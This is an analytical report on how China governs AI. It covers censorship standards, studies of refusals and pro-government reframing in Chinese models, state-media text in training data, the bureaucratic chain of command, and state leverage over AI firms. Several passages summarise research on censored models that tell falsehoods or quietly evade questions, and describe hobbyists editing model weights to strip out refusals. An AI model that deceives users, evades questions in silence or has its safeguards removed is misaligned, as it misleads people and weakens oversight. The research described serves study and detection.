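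The CAC enforces the rules. After a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their political filters. CSET is less sure that the CAC enforces the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

### One question, from rule to answer

Article 4 forbids inciting separatism or undermining national unity, and the standard repeats this as one of its 31 risks. A developer needs at least 50 test questions and 200 keywords for that risk, so somebody has to decide what counts as undermining national unity. For example, they may have to decide whether it covers a user asking a chatbot, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?"

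One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped to draft the standard, puts efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under that heading. This goes well beyond the legal text, since a person looking for an exchange programme isn't inciting anyone. But a developer who follows the samples will remove some material about these efforts from the training data and reward cautious answers during later training. Companies don't publish their question banks, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them included this question.

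The China Media Project, a research group, put the question to three models in English. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 recommended no programmes and gave a stock statement about the government's work to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones and advised appreciating Uyghur culture within the limits of national unity. The researchers reached the DeepSeek model through an outside host, so DeepSeek's own app could not have filtered the answer. All three companies work under the same rule but evidently had some room to interpret it.

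### How often models refuse or distort

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they scored, although BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

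The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of the gap on the sensitive ones. However, most of the models date from 2023, and the questions ask for information, whereas an agent would be asked to carry out tasks.

For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four recent Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 per cent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it directed the user to official channels. American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing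 23 per cent of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 per cent of those to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This resembles the censorship of Chinese social media, where earlier research found that censors often allowed criticism but deleted posts that might lead people to organise. The models were less selective than those censors, and refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised the government.

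The strong result is about China and comes from comparisons within each model. The results don't show that Chinese models are more cautious about politics in general. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant.

Counting refusals misses answers that evade a political question or advance the government's account. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials on subjects such as Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly declining it, compared with 2 per cent in English. Asking in Chinese also roughly tripled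 the odds of an answer that advanced the government's account. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers advancing that account became more common.

The standard's 5 per cent limit on wrongful refusals gives developers a reason to move in this direction. Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the four Qwen models also differ in size and design. Users may not notice that something is missing from a fluent official account, as they would with a refusal.

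That makes some of the milder results hard to interpret. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts, while DeepSeek's R1 showed strong censorship. Alibaba may have applied the rules less strictly, or its model may have answered more of the questions with the official position.

Russian companies' models behave similarly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused Russian-language questions about political figures.

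### Training data, later training or an outer filter

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own interface, which sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", probably from an outer filter. Such a filter is easy to remove, and anyone who downloads the model can run it elsewhere without the filter.

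But downloaded models still refuse and distort, so some of the behaviour must come from training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests that it comes from the later training, in which developers shape how a model answers. Researchers took an early version of Qwen2.5, trained only to predict text, and adjusted it until its internal activity on harmless prompts matched that of the finished model. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on sensitive Chinese ones. The same procedure left no such gap in Meta's Llama 2. The experiment can't show that developers intended the behaviour.

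Pan and Xu's results also suggest that Chinese-language training data is not the main cause of refusals. If it were, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their sample released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least, but its academic origins might explain that equally well.

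The effect can spread through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it. The censorship seems to weaken in the process, since *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that a Llama model distilled from R1 told falsehoods much less often than R1 did.

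Political slant is harder to remove from a model than refusals to answer. Hobbyists can edit a model's weights so that it stops refusing, and many people in Taiwan can run such versions of Chinese models on their own computers. According to *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), this edit removes the refusals but leaves a bias about Taiwan that depends on the script the user writes in.

### State media in models built elsewhere

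Some of those opinions come from text that the Party put on the internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched state-scripted news articles or articles from the Party's study app. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

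The researchers tested the effect of such text by giving Llama 2 extra training on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of cases. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version with the most training on scripted news called China a democratic country.

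The same slant appears in American commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. On other subjects, their judgments split about evenly. Across 37 countries with their own dominant language, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues have repeated several of these tests on newer models. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they train their models on, but the Llama experiment shows that the mechanism works.

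Waight and colleagues think the Party's influence on American models has so far been unintentional. The Party was writing for Chinese readers, but its text also shaped models that it has no power to regulate. A government that understood this could start publishing text in order to influence models.

American developers may carry over foreign restrictions in another way. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from American companies and DeepSeek (Fortune, 2026). The American models sometimes acted as though an authoritarian country's speech limits applied to users living elsewhere.

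Applications built on Chinese models can also have such limits. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on Qwen, that repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government. The second effect is surprising because no Chinese rule obviously requires it. One chatbot is weak evidence, but training a model to protect one government may also make it less critical of others.

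### Whether censorship makes models deceptive or weaker

Chinese AI models trained to withhold facts learn to deceive on the censored subjects. Some people expect this, or a loss of capability, to handicap Chinese AI. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong, choosing questions that tended to produce false answers. One of the models normally revealed 26 per cent of the relevant facts over repeated attempts. After extra training on general examples of honesty, none of them about China, it revealed 73 per cent, so the facts must already have been in the model. Both models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could.

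The main experiments didn't test whether a model that lies about Tiananmen also lies about unrelated subjects such as chemistry. They do suggest that the lying is not deeply ingrained, because the models became much more truthful when 16 unrelated factual questions and answers came before a sensitive question, and also after further training on ordinary chat. A general disposition to deceive would probably be harder to change, but none of the methods removed every false answer.

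The evidence for a loss of ability is weaker still. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes an edited version of R1 that answers sensitive questions without refusing and largely keeps its benchmark scores. If censorship were tied to the model's general ability, removing it should have changed the scores more. In a test by Liu and colleagues, three of the four Chinese models correctly classified 95 per cent of simple political criticism as voicing an opinion rather than organising people, but this distinction often made no difference to whether they helped.

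Censorship makes the models less useful. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall and got a refusal, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao. Liu and colleagues describe a more serious problem for the regime, which learns about corrupt officials and failed policies from public criticism. A model that refuses to help people criticise the government cuts off some of that information.

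A censored model still contains the facts it withholds, so a developer could give citizens the censored version and the leader's office an uncensored one.

### Rules for speech and goals for action

China's system works as well as it does partly because speech is easy to test. A grader can read a question and an answer and decide within a minute or so whether the answer breaks a rule. Most of the rules are also prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by doing nothing.

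A ruler would want an AGI to act and achieve things. Suppose officials told it to keep a province stable for a year. It could raise pensions, replace an unpopular county chief, arrest petitioners or falsify the protest figures, and all four might lead to the same report of calm at the end of the year. No question bank contains the right answer, the effects of each choice would take months to appear, and nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise. Refusing would not help either, because a system that did nothing would fail at the task.

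The pass marks would also need to be higher. A chatbot that gives a prohibited answer one time in ten is tolerable when an outer filter catches many of the failures and the usual harm is that someone shares a screenshot. An agent that could deploy police or transfer money would have to fail far less often. Developers could set a stricter mark, but they can only test for situations they have thought of. Monthly updates to the question bank keep up with new slogans because censors see the slogans spread. For the first leadership crisis after an AGI arrived, there would be no earlier examples to add.

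Some prohibitions would carry over fairly well from chatbots to agents. The requests in Liu and colleagues' study were for practical help, and a rule against helping citizens organise could apply to an agent as easily as to a chatbot. Developers could test the rule in simulated tasks. They would probably make it too broad, as they have with criticism, but for the Party that is safer than making it too narrow.

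A model loyal to Xi Jinping and one loyal to the Central Committee could both pass current tests, so the tests provide almost no evidence about whom a system would obey if its rulers disagreed. The list of 31 risks includes incitement to subvert state power, but in a power struggle among the leaders, each side would accuse the other of that. None of the risks covers a leader who asks for help arresting his colleagues against party rules.

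The standard also defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. A model that Beijing kept for the leader's office would fall outside that definition, so it would not have to pass even these tests.

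## Senior officials and ministries: who turns a leader's wishes into objectives

To build a system, engineers need more than a leader's wish for stability. In China, officials at several levels would turn that wish into instructions, and most of these officials work for organisations with their own concerns.

Suppose Xi tells the Politburo that AI should help officials deal with social risks before they grow. The police ministry would probably take "risks" to mean gatherings and repeat petitioners. The internet regulator would think of posts that spread quickly, and the economic planners of layoffs. Engineers working for the police would train a model to predict protests, while those working for the planners would train one to predict factory closures. Local officials would use the first model to detain people before they protested and the second to arrange loans before factories closed.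 Both teams could truthfully report that they were carrying out Xi's instruction.

### The Chinese chain of command

The Politburo Standing Committee, which has seven members including Xi, is at the top. Below it are the central commissions, Party bodies of senior officials that each set policy across ministries in one field. Some began as "leading small groups". Commissions meet only occasionally. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) reports that the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party set up in March 2023, had held three full meetings by the start of 2024. Much therefore depends on a commission's permanent office, which drafts its papers and follows up its decisions. In AI, two of these offices are also government bodies under another name.

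Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) is the most useful public guide to this system, though he warns that outsiders struggle to follow the turf wars and that parts of it are informed speculation.

| Body | Senior official | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission (Party) | Ding Xuexiang | Chooses major research projects and directs national laboratories |
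| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Party) | Cai Qi | Gives political direction on the internet and AI |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Zhuang Rongwen | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; doubles as the cyberspace commission's office |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Zheng Shanjie | Coordinates AI policy among ministries, runs AI+ and plans computing infrastructure |
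| Ministry of Science and Technology | Yin Hejun | Funds research and advises leaders; doubles as the science commission's office |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who oversees it | Promotes AI in industry and supplies standards and testing |

The ministries, the CAC and the NDRC write almost all the regulations, and the State Council issues the big development plans. The commissions above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with technical requirements. Cai Qi is therefore unlikely to have chosen the pass marks in the 2025 safety standard.

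The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is a government planning agency, not a Party commission. After ChatGPT revealed an alarming gap with the United States, China's leaders apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm a report that an NDRC deputy head leads a working group for the purpose. However, two public signs suggest that the NDRC has this role. Since mid-2023 it has appeared second among the signatories of important AI regulations, and the State Council put it in charge of carrying out AI+.

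The lead role in AI policy has shifted over time. When the State Council issued its AI plan in 2017, the science ministry coordinated the work and the CAC had only a marginal part, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The CAC became central once models could write for the public. This affects objectives, because a science ministry tends to judge a model by what it can discover, while an agency that developed around censorship looks first at the text it produces.

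Specialists have given different accounts of who runs the cyberspace commission. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* that Xi chairs it and Ding heads its office. Sheehan names Cai as chairman.

The evidence favours Sheehan. Three official sources told the South China Morning Post that Xi had given Cai the post, and one of them dated the change to the first half of 2023 (*Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*). The Party did not announce it, which may explain the confusion. *Xi Jinping's 'chief of staff' Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm* (Ma, 2026) lists several of Cai's positions but not this one, so the evidence for Cai's chairmanship is still unofficial.

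Zhuang Rongwen directs both the commission's office and the CAC, and he is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. The CAC's website gave these titles on 1 December when it reprinted his article in the Party journal *Qiushi* (2026). Ding leads the science commission, a post he still held in January according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reported that he discussed AI governance with foreign executives in October as a vice-premier and Standing Committee member.

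Neither Ding nor Cai could run a full national AGI project with his present powers. Patel assumed that a large AI effort would fall to Ding's science commission, while Shih expected the cyberspace commission to handle it because the Party cares most about security. But the project would also need electricity and data centres, which are the NDRC's responsibility. Shih told Patel that this could justify a separate leading group for AGI, although he didn't expect one. If Xi created such a group, with authority over chips and electricity as well as research, it would be one of the clearest signs that China had moved from steering an industry to directing a single project.

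Officials might not publicly announce a national AGI project even after approving it. Yin has said that the science commission approved several major national projects, but Cheung found that officials had announced only one of them, on minerals and the deep earth.

### Whether anyone can argue with Xi

Shih thinks the commissions have changed how China's leaders make decisions. When the Standing Committee made most decisions, its members were formally equal, and they debated and occasionally overturned the general secretary's position. Under Xi, many decisions moved to small groups and commissions, which the most senior member always chairs. In a group that Xi chairs, the premier might have comparable formal standing, but the other members are vice-premiers, ministers and provincial governors, and Shih says none of them would debate a policy with Xi. Politburo members also used to have some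 freedom in their own fields, but now they risk being purged if Xi thinks they are stalling.

This argument doesn't quite fit AI, because Xi chairs neither of the two commissions most concerned with it. Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* treats Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi is delegating more, and quotes an analyst who thought Xi felt more secure than in his first two terms.

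Delegation hasn't obviously brought back debate, though. Cai still answers to Xi, and he read out a directive from Xi at a cybersecurity meeting in 2023. Cheung concludes that Xi also has the final say over the science commission. Within each commission, the chairman outranks the ministers, as Xi would. Real argument is most likely between Cai and Ding, who both sit on the Standing Committee and have run Xi's office. If they disagreed about who should control a powerful model, only Xi could settle it.

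When nobody argues in the meeting, the papers written beforehand matter more. Shih describes aides handing Xi a briefing book of policy options and asking him to choose one. An aide can influence the result by leaving an option out. For example, Xi might choose between a security model trained on police data and one trained on police and internet data without learning that engineers had proposed a model to forecast unemployment.

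Some experts also reach Xi by lecturing to the Politburo. The leaders know in advance what a lecturer will say, but Shih has heard from speakers that the questions afterwards are unscripted. Xi's closing remarks then become policy, so a lecturer who answers one question well could influence a national objective more than a ministry's long report does.

### How ministries reshape orders

Older research deals with what happens after the leaders have decided. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy projects for *Policy Making in China* (1988) and found that authority below the top leaders was split among many offices. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other binding orders. A large project needs the cooperation of many such bodies, and each can delay it. They therefore bargain, and the project changes as a result. Political scientists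 call this fragmented authoritarianism. Andrew Mertha later studied disputes over dams and found that journalists, activists and minor officials had joined the bargaining.

Chinese agencies have had similar contests over AI policy. In 2024 Chinese specialists wanted a national AI safety institute, partly so that China could join an international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations. In 2023 the leadership had moved some power over data from the CAC to a new agency under the NDRC. The agency's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. The science ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of AI research, but the industry ministry led work on the regulation that came out in 2025.

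When the science ministry became the science commission's office in 2023, it moved much closer to the top leaders but lost its high-technology industrial zones to the industry ministry. Cheung adds that many scientists resent the ministry because officials with little scientific expertise control research money.

The AI+ programme has changed as ministries carried it out. According to the United States Studies Centre, the State Council named the programme's priorities in August 2025 but left regions and institutions to act according to their own "specific conditions". Within about ten days the National Energy Administration had its own version, written with the NDRC. Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* notes that this version set a more ambitious timeline, with China to reach a world-leading level in AI for energy by 2030. The industry ministry's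 *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which the CAC and the NDRC also signed, put unusual stress on AI agents.

In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry led eight departments in issuing a version of the State Council's order that focused on consumers. According to Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People*, it relies mostly on subsidies, financing and investment funds. Sheehan reports rumours in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the NDRC, meanwhile, was growing worried that AI would put people out of work and had commissioned a major study. Without disobeying the State Council, each of these bodies turned the same order into work that suited the staff, money and powers it already had.

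Provinces can also carry out an order too enthusiastically. Local AI spending left national data centres with idle computing power, and in January 2026 Xi warned provincial governments against reckless investment, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human race*. A new data centre is easy to photograph and count, but it is much harder for a province to find out whether anyone is using it well.

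Officials also use the leader's words to claim authority over new areas. In his *Qiushi* article, Zhuang quotes Xi's statement that the Party can't stay in power for long if it fails to master the internet. He describes a regulator's job that now extends from online information to algorithms, large models and AI agents, and from content to behaviour. The Ministry of State Security, like the CAC, wants a larger role. In September its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* observed after a 2018 reform that a stronger CAC still lacked absolute power and that its mandate overlapped with those of the police and industry ministries. Zhuang's call for closer coordination between departments suggests that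 the overlap remains.

Shih's account is compatible with the older research, because a minister who would never contradict Xi in a meeting can still choose a definition, a data source or a deadline afterwards. But the idea of fragmented authoritarianism comes mainly from studies of economic projects under earlier leaders, and Lieberthal cautioned that bargaining might matter less in fields such as propaganda and the military. An AGI for the security services would be closer to those fields than to an economic project such as a dam.

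The ministries would also be less able to change a prohibition than a goal such as stability, because a prohibition leaves them far less to interpret. Their bargaining would be poor protection against a leader who meant to misuse the system. It can delay and alter an order, but it gives nobody the right to refuse one, and the leader could avoid most of it by running a small project from his own office.

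### Bad news and the dictator's dilemma

The leader would also depend on these officials to tell him whether the system worked. Egorov and Sonin (2024) argue in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule. Their ministries, advisers and intelligence services fail to inform them. Rulers often organise these bodies in ways that make the failure more likely, and their preference for loyal subordinates over competent ones contributes to it.

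The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the best-known explanation of the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A ruler can hold on to power by frightening people or by buying their support. The more he frightens them, the less willing they are to say what they think, so he knows less about threats and can't tell real supporters from people who are only pretending. In Wintrobe's version, more repression can therefore leave him less secure.

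Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, built a formal model of when this problem arises. In their model, it arises only if the regime is so repressive that nobody, including the opposition, can tell how popular the ruler is. The ruler must then either mobilise his security forces when there may be no threat or hold back when the danger may be real.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a revolt is 10 per cent. The ruler loses 10 units if he mobilises, which always works, and 100 if a revolt goes unopposed. His average loss is then 10 whether he mobilises or holds back. If he knew when a revolt was coming, he could mobilise only then, and his average loss would fall to 1. Not knowing would harm him much less if a revolt were almost certain or almost impossible, because he could then guess and usually be right.

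Gehlbach and colleagues find that semi-competitive elections, in which opponents can run but not on equal terms, can ease the dilemma by revealing discontent in a controlled way. The ruler may then repress more, because repression no longer leaves him so badly informed.

In an AI project, staff would hide failures instead of discontent. For example, engineers might test a model meant to obey the leader's office and find that it ignores 3 orders in 100. Their director could drop the hardest tests as unrealistic and report 1 in 100. The ministry could then report that the model has beaten its target, and the commission could tell the leader that it is ready. By Wintrobe's reasoning, harsher punishment for failure would lead each of them to leave out more. The leader would then face a choice much like the one in the 2026 model, between a long, costly retest that may be unnecessary and immediate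 use of a system that may fail him in a crisis.

The engineers' silence would also hinder the leader's rivals. A minister who wanted to exploit the model's disobedience would first have to learn about it, and the engineers would have little reason to trust him. The leader's closest equivalent to a controlled election might be a second laboratory that reported directly to him and benefited from finding faults in the first laboratory's model. He could then learn about some failures while still punishing failure elsewhere. The comparison is loose because Gehlbach and colleagues model popular discontent, not test results, and because engineers in democracies also hide failures from their bosses.

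Chinese officials have good reason to be afraid. In July 2026 the Party expelled Ma Xingrui, whom Shih had named a year earlier as one of the well-trained engineers in the Politburo. Reuters' *China investigates retired top media censor* reported the expulsion and noted that Lu Wei, once China's internet chief, had been sentenced to 14 years in prison. The authorities accused both men of corruption, not of running failed projects. The cases are evidence that senior officials can be expelled or imprisoned, but not that Beijing punishes honest reports.

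Some technical knowledge does reach the top. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) records that Yu Xiaohui, who had run the industry ministry's main institute for AI standards and testing, became a vice-minister there in September. Shih also thinks that experts have many channels for informing China's leaders. In his view, the Party makes bad decisions mostly because it refuses to give up any power, even when it could survive the loss and the public would benefit. Better reporting would not fix that, because a leader might know that a model was unreliable and still use it rather than share a decision with his colleagues.

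### The Soviet atomic project

Stalin avoided much of this ministerial bargaining when he built an atomic bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, his government created a Special Committee to run the work. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, head of the NKVD, the ministry of police and prison camps. The members included the head of economic planning, several industrial managers, the senior party official Georgy Malenkov, and the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. A new directorate under the committee ran the mines, factories and laboratories. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, describes how the project took materials and people, including prisoners for construction, from the rest of a ruined economy.

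Stalin's wish was easy to state, but fear still influenced how Beria carried it out. Soviet physicists were designing a lighter and more powerful bomb, but Beria preferred to copy the American plutonium bomb, whose design Soviet spies had obtained, because it had already worked. The project tested the copy in August 1949 and the Soviet design in 1951. Beria also used the spies' reports to check what his scientists told him, which gave him information that didn't depend on their courage to tell him the truth.

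The scientists had some leverage because Stalin couldn't replace them. In 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who held the baton but couldn't read the score. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee and later removed him from his institute, but didn't have him arrested. In 1949 the authorities cancelled a conference that had been expected to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as philosophically unsound. According to later recollections that Holloway cites, Kurchatov had warned Beria that without those theories there would be no bomb. Geneticists had nothing comparable to offer, and Stalin had let their opponents destroy the field in 1948. Even the physicists could protect only their work and some of their colleagues, and had no say in what Stalin did with the weapon.

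Stalin's death in March 1953 left Beria in charge of both the police and the atomic project. On 26 June his colleagues in the party's top body confronted him at a Kremlin meeting, and army officers they had secretly brought in arrested him. Running the atomic project didn't protect him, because he couldn't use the bomb against the people in the room. At a Central Committee meeting in July, his colleagues accused him, among many other things, of preparing to test a hydrogen bomb without telling them. They had him shot in December. By then they had moved the project to a new ministry under Vyacheslav Malyshev, and its scientists had tested their first thermonuclear device on 12 August, less than seven weeks after the arrest.

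China has its own precedent in the Central Special Commission, which the Party set up in 1962 to oversee the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. Cheung regards the present science commission as a partial return to that model, but adds that it oversees a much larger and more commercial system. Mao's China had no companies like Tencent or DeepSeek, with customers to serve and products to sell.

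The comparison between the Soviet bomb project and AGI is weakest on how a leader would recognise success. Nobody at the test site could have hidden a bomb's failure to explode from Stalin for long, whereas false reports of calm from a province could go unchallenged for years. The Soviet scientists also knew that a bomb was possible and had a working design to copy, but nobody has yet built an AGI.

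An AGI would also be far more useful than a bomb in a power struggle. It might have found the plot against Beria in his colleagues' messages, and it might do enough of the research itself to make rulers less dependent on scientists. The reactors and weapons plants kept running when Malyshev took over from Beria, but a model trained to obey Beria personally might have refused to work for the men who arrested him.

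## State-owned and private firms: what rulers can order and firms can resist

Beria's physicists worked in state-owned Soviet institutes, but most of the researchers building China's leading models work for private companies. Some of those companies had their own goals before any ministry took an interest in them.

### How owners shape a system's goals

An owner decides what a company spends money on, which affects what its models learn to do. Shih told Patel that DeepSeek was the most helpful model he had found for following Chinese policy. He thinks this is because it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng. Government announcements move Chinese share prices, so a fund would want a model that detects them. Shih inferred this from using the product, and a large share of official text in the training data could also explain DeepSeek's helpfulness.

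When the state owns a company, its managers answer to officials, who may care less about profit. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A city that owned an AI developer would probably push it towards products that improved those results.

State finance pushes private companies in a similar direction. Shih says China's state banks will lend to a company in a strategic sector even if it may never make money, provided it can produce what the government wants. The banks can't judge the technology, so they send applications to an expert group at the industry ministry. A developer that needs such a loan has a reason to propose something the group will like.

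### What officials can do to a company

A party cell is a Communist Party organisation inside a firm, ministry or institute. Party rules require one wherever three or more party members work. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the cell promotes party policy and checks that the firm obeys the law. The cell gives officials information and a way to pass on requests, but no formal vote on what the engineers build.

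There is no well-documented case of a cell changing an AI model's objectives. The nearest evidence concerns stopping a system, which is a much cruder power than choosing its goals. Shih said in 2025 that he was "all but certain" that one or more people at DeepSeek's headquarters could "pull the plug", because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. He imagined them doing this if a model produced material about Falun Gong faster than the censors could control it.

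A golden share is a small state holding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a board seat. The closest case at an AI laboratory is DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026. Most backers had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they received no votes and cannot sell for five years. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports one exception, a state fund for the AI industry, which invested directly, received votes and can sell at any time.

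Those votes give the state fund little power. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) puts the fund's investment at about 1 billion yuan and Liang's control at roughly 84 per cent. At a company valuation of about 400 billion yuan, the fund would own around 0.25 per cent. It gained a direct relationship with Liang and probably a better view of the company's affairs, but no power to overrule him unless it also has an unreported veto.

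State investment funds let officials decide which developers can afford to grow. DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, in October 2026. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information, reports that state money made up about 27 per cent of this round, compared with 2 per cent of the first. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that registration records list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors. The 27 per cent is a share of the money raised, so the state's share of the company must be far smaller.

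A founder with enough money can limit the state's role. According to Meta.mk's Macedonian summary, *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*, the *Financial Times* reported in May that China's main state chip fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that its founder, Liang, instead put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, and that companies planning to expand often resist because state ownership can become a liability abroad.

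Procurement gives officials more direct influence over what a system is for. Public contracts had already pushed Z.ai towards domestic chips, and buyers can also specify tasks. If a province sought bids for a system that ranks petitioners by the trouble they might cause, the winning company would have to train one.

Officials who allocate chips and electricity can influence how large a model a company trains and how many people it can serve. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes Trump as saying that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". Trump is not a neutral source on Chinese policy, but DeepSeek has adapted to domestic hardware by optimising its V4 model for Huawei's chips. State companies also run China's electricity grid, and power subsidies already favour Chinese chips.

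Officials have less control over training. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they use through partners abroad. Companies that do this depend less on Beijing for computing power and more on Washington.

Travel limits let officials decide which researchers may leave the country. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to go abroad. The authorities chose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. By September the rule covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site summarising Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to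 protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that new State Council regulations also allow exit bans on people who break technology export rules.

The government is extending its control over foreign sales too. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for models, including 2 trillion parameters, 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and a place among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, is large enough to qualify.

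The proposal began to affect companies while it was still a draft. Exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered within a week. Officials can therefore know about these transfers in advance, even when they allow them.

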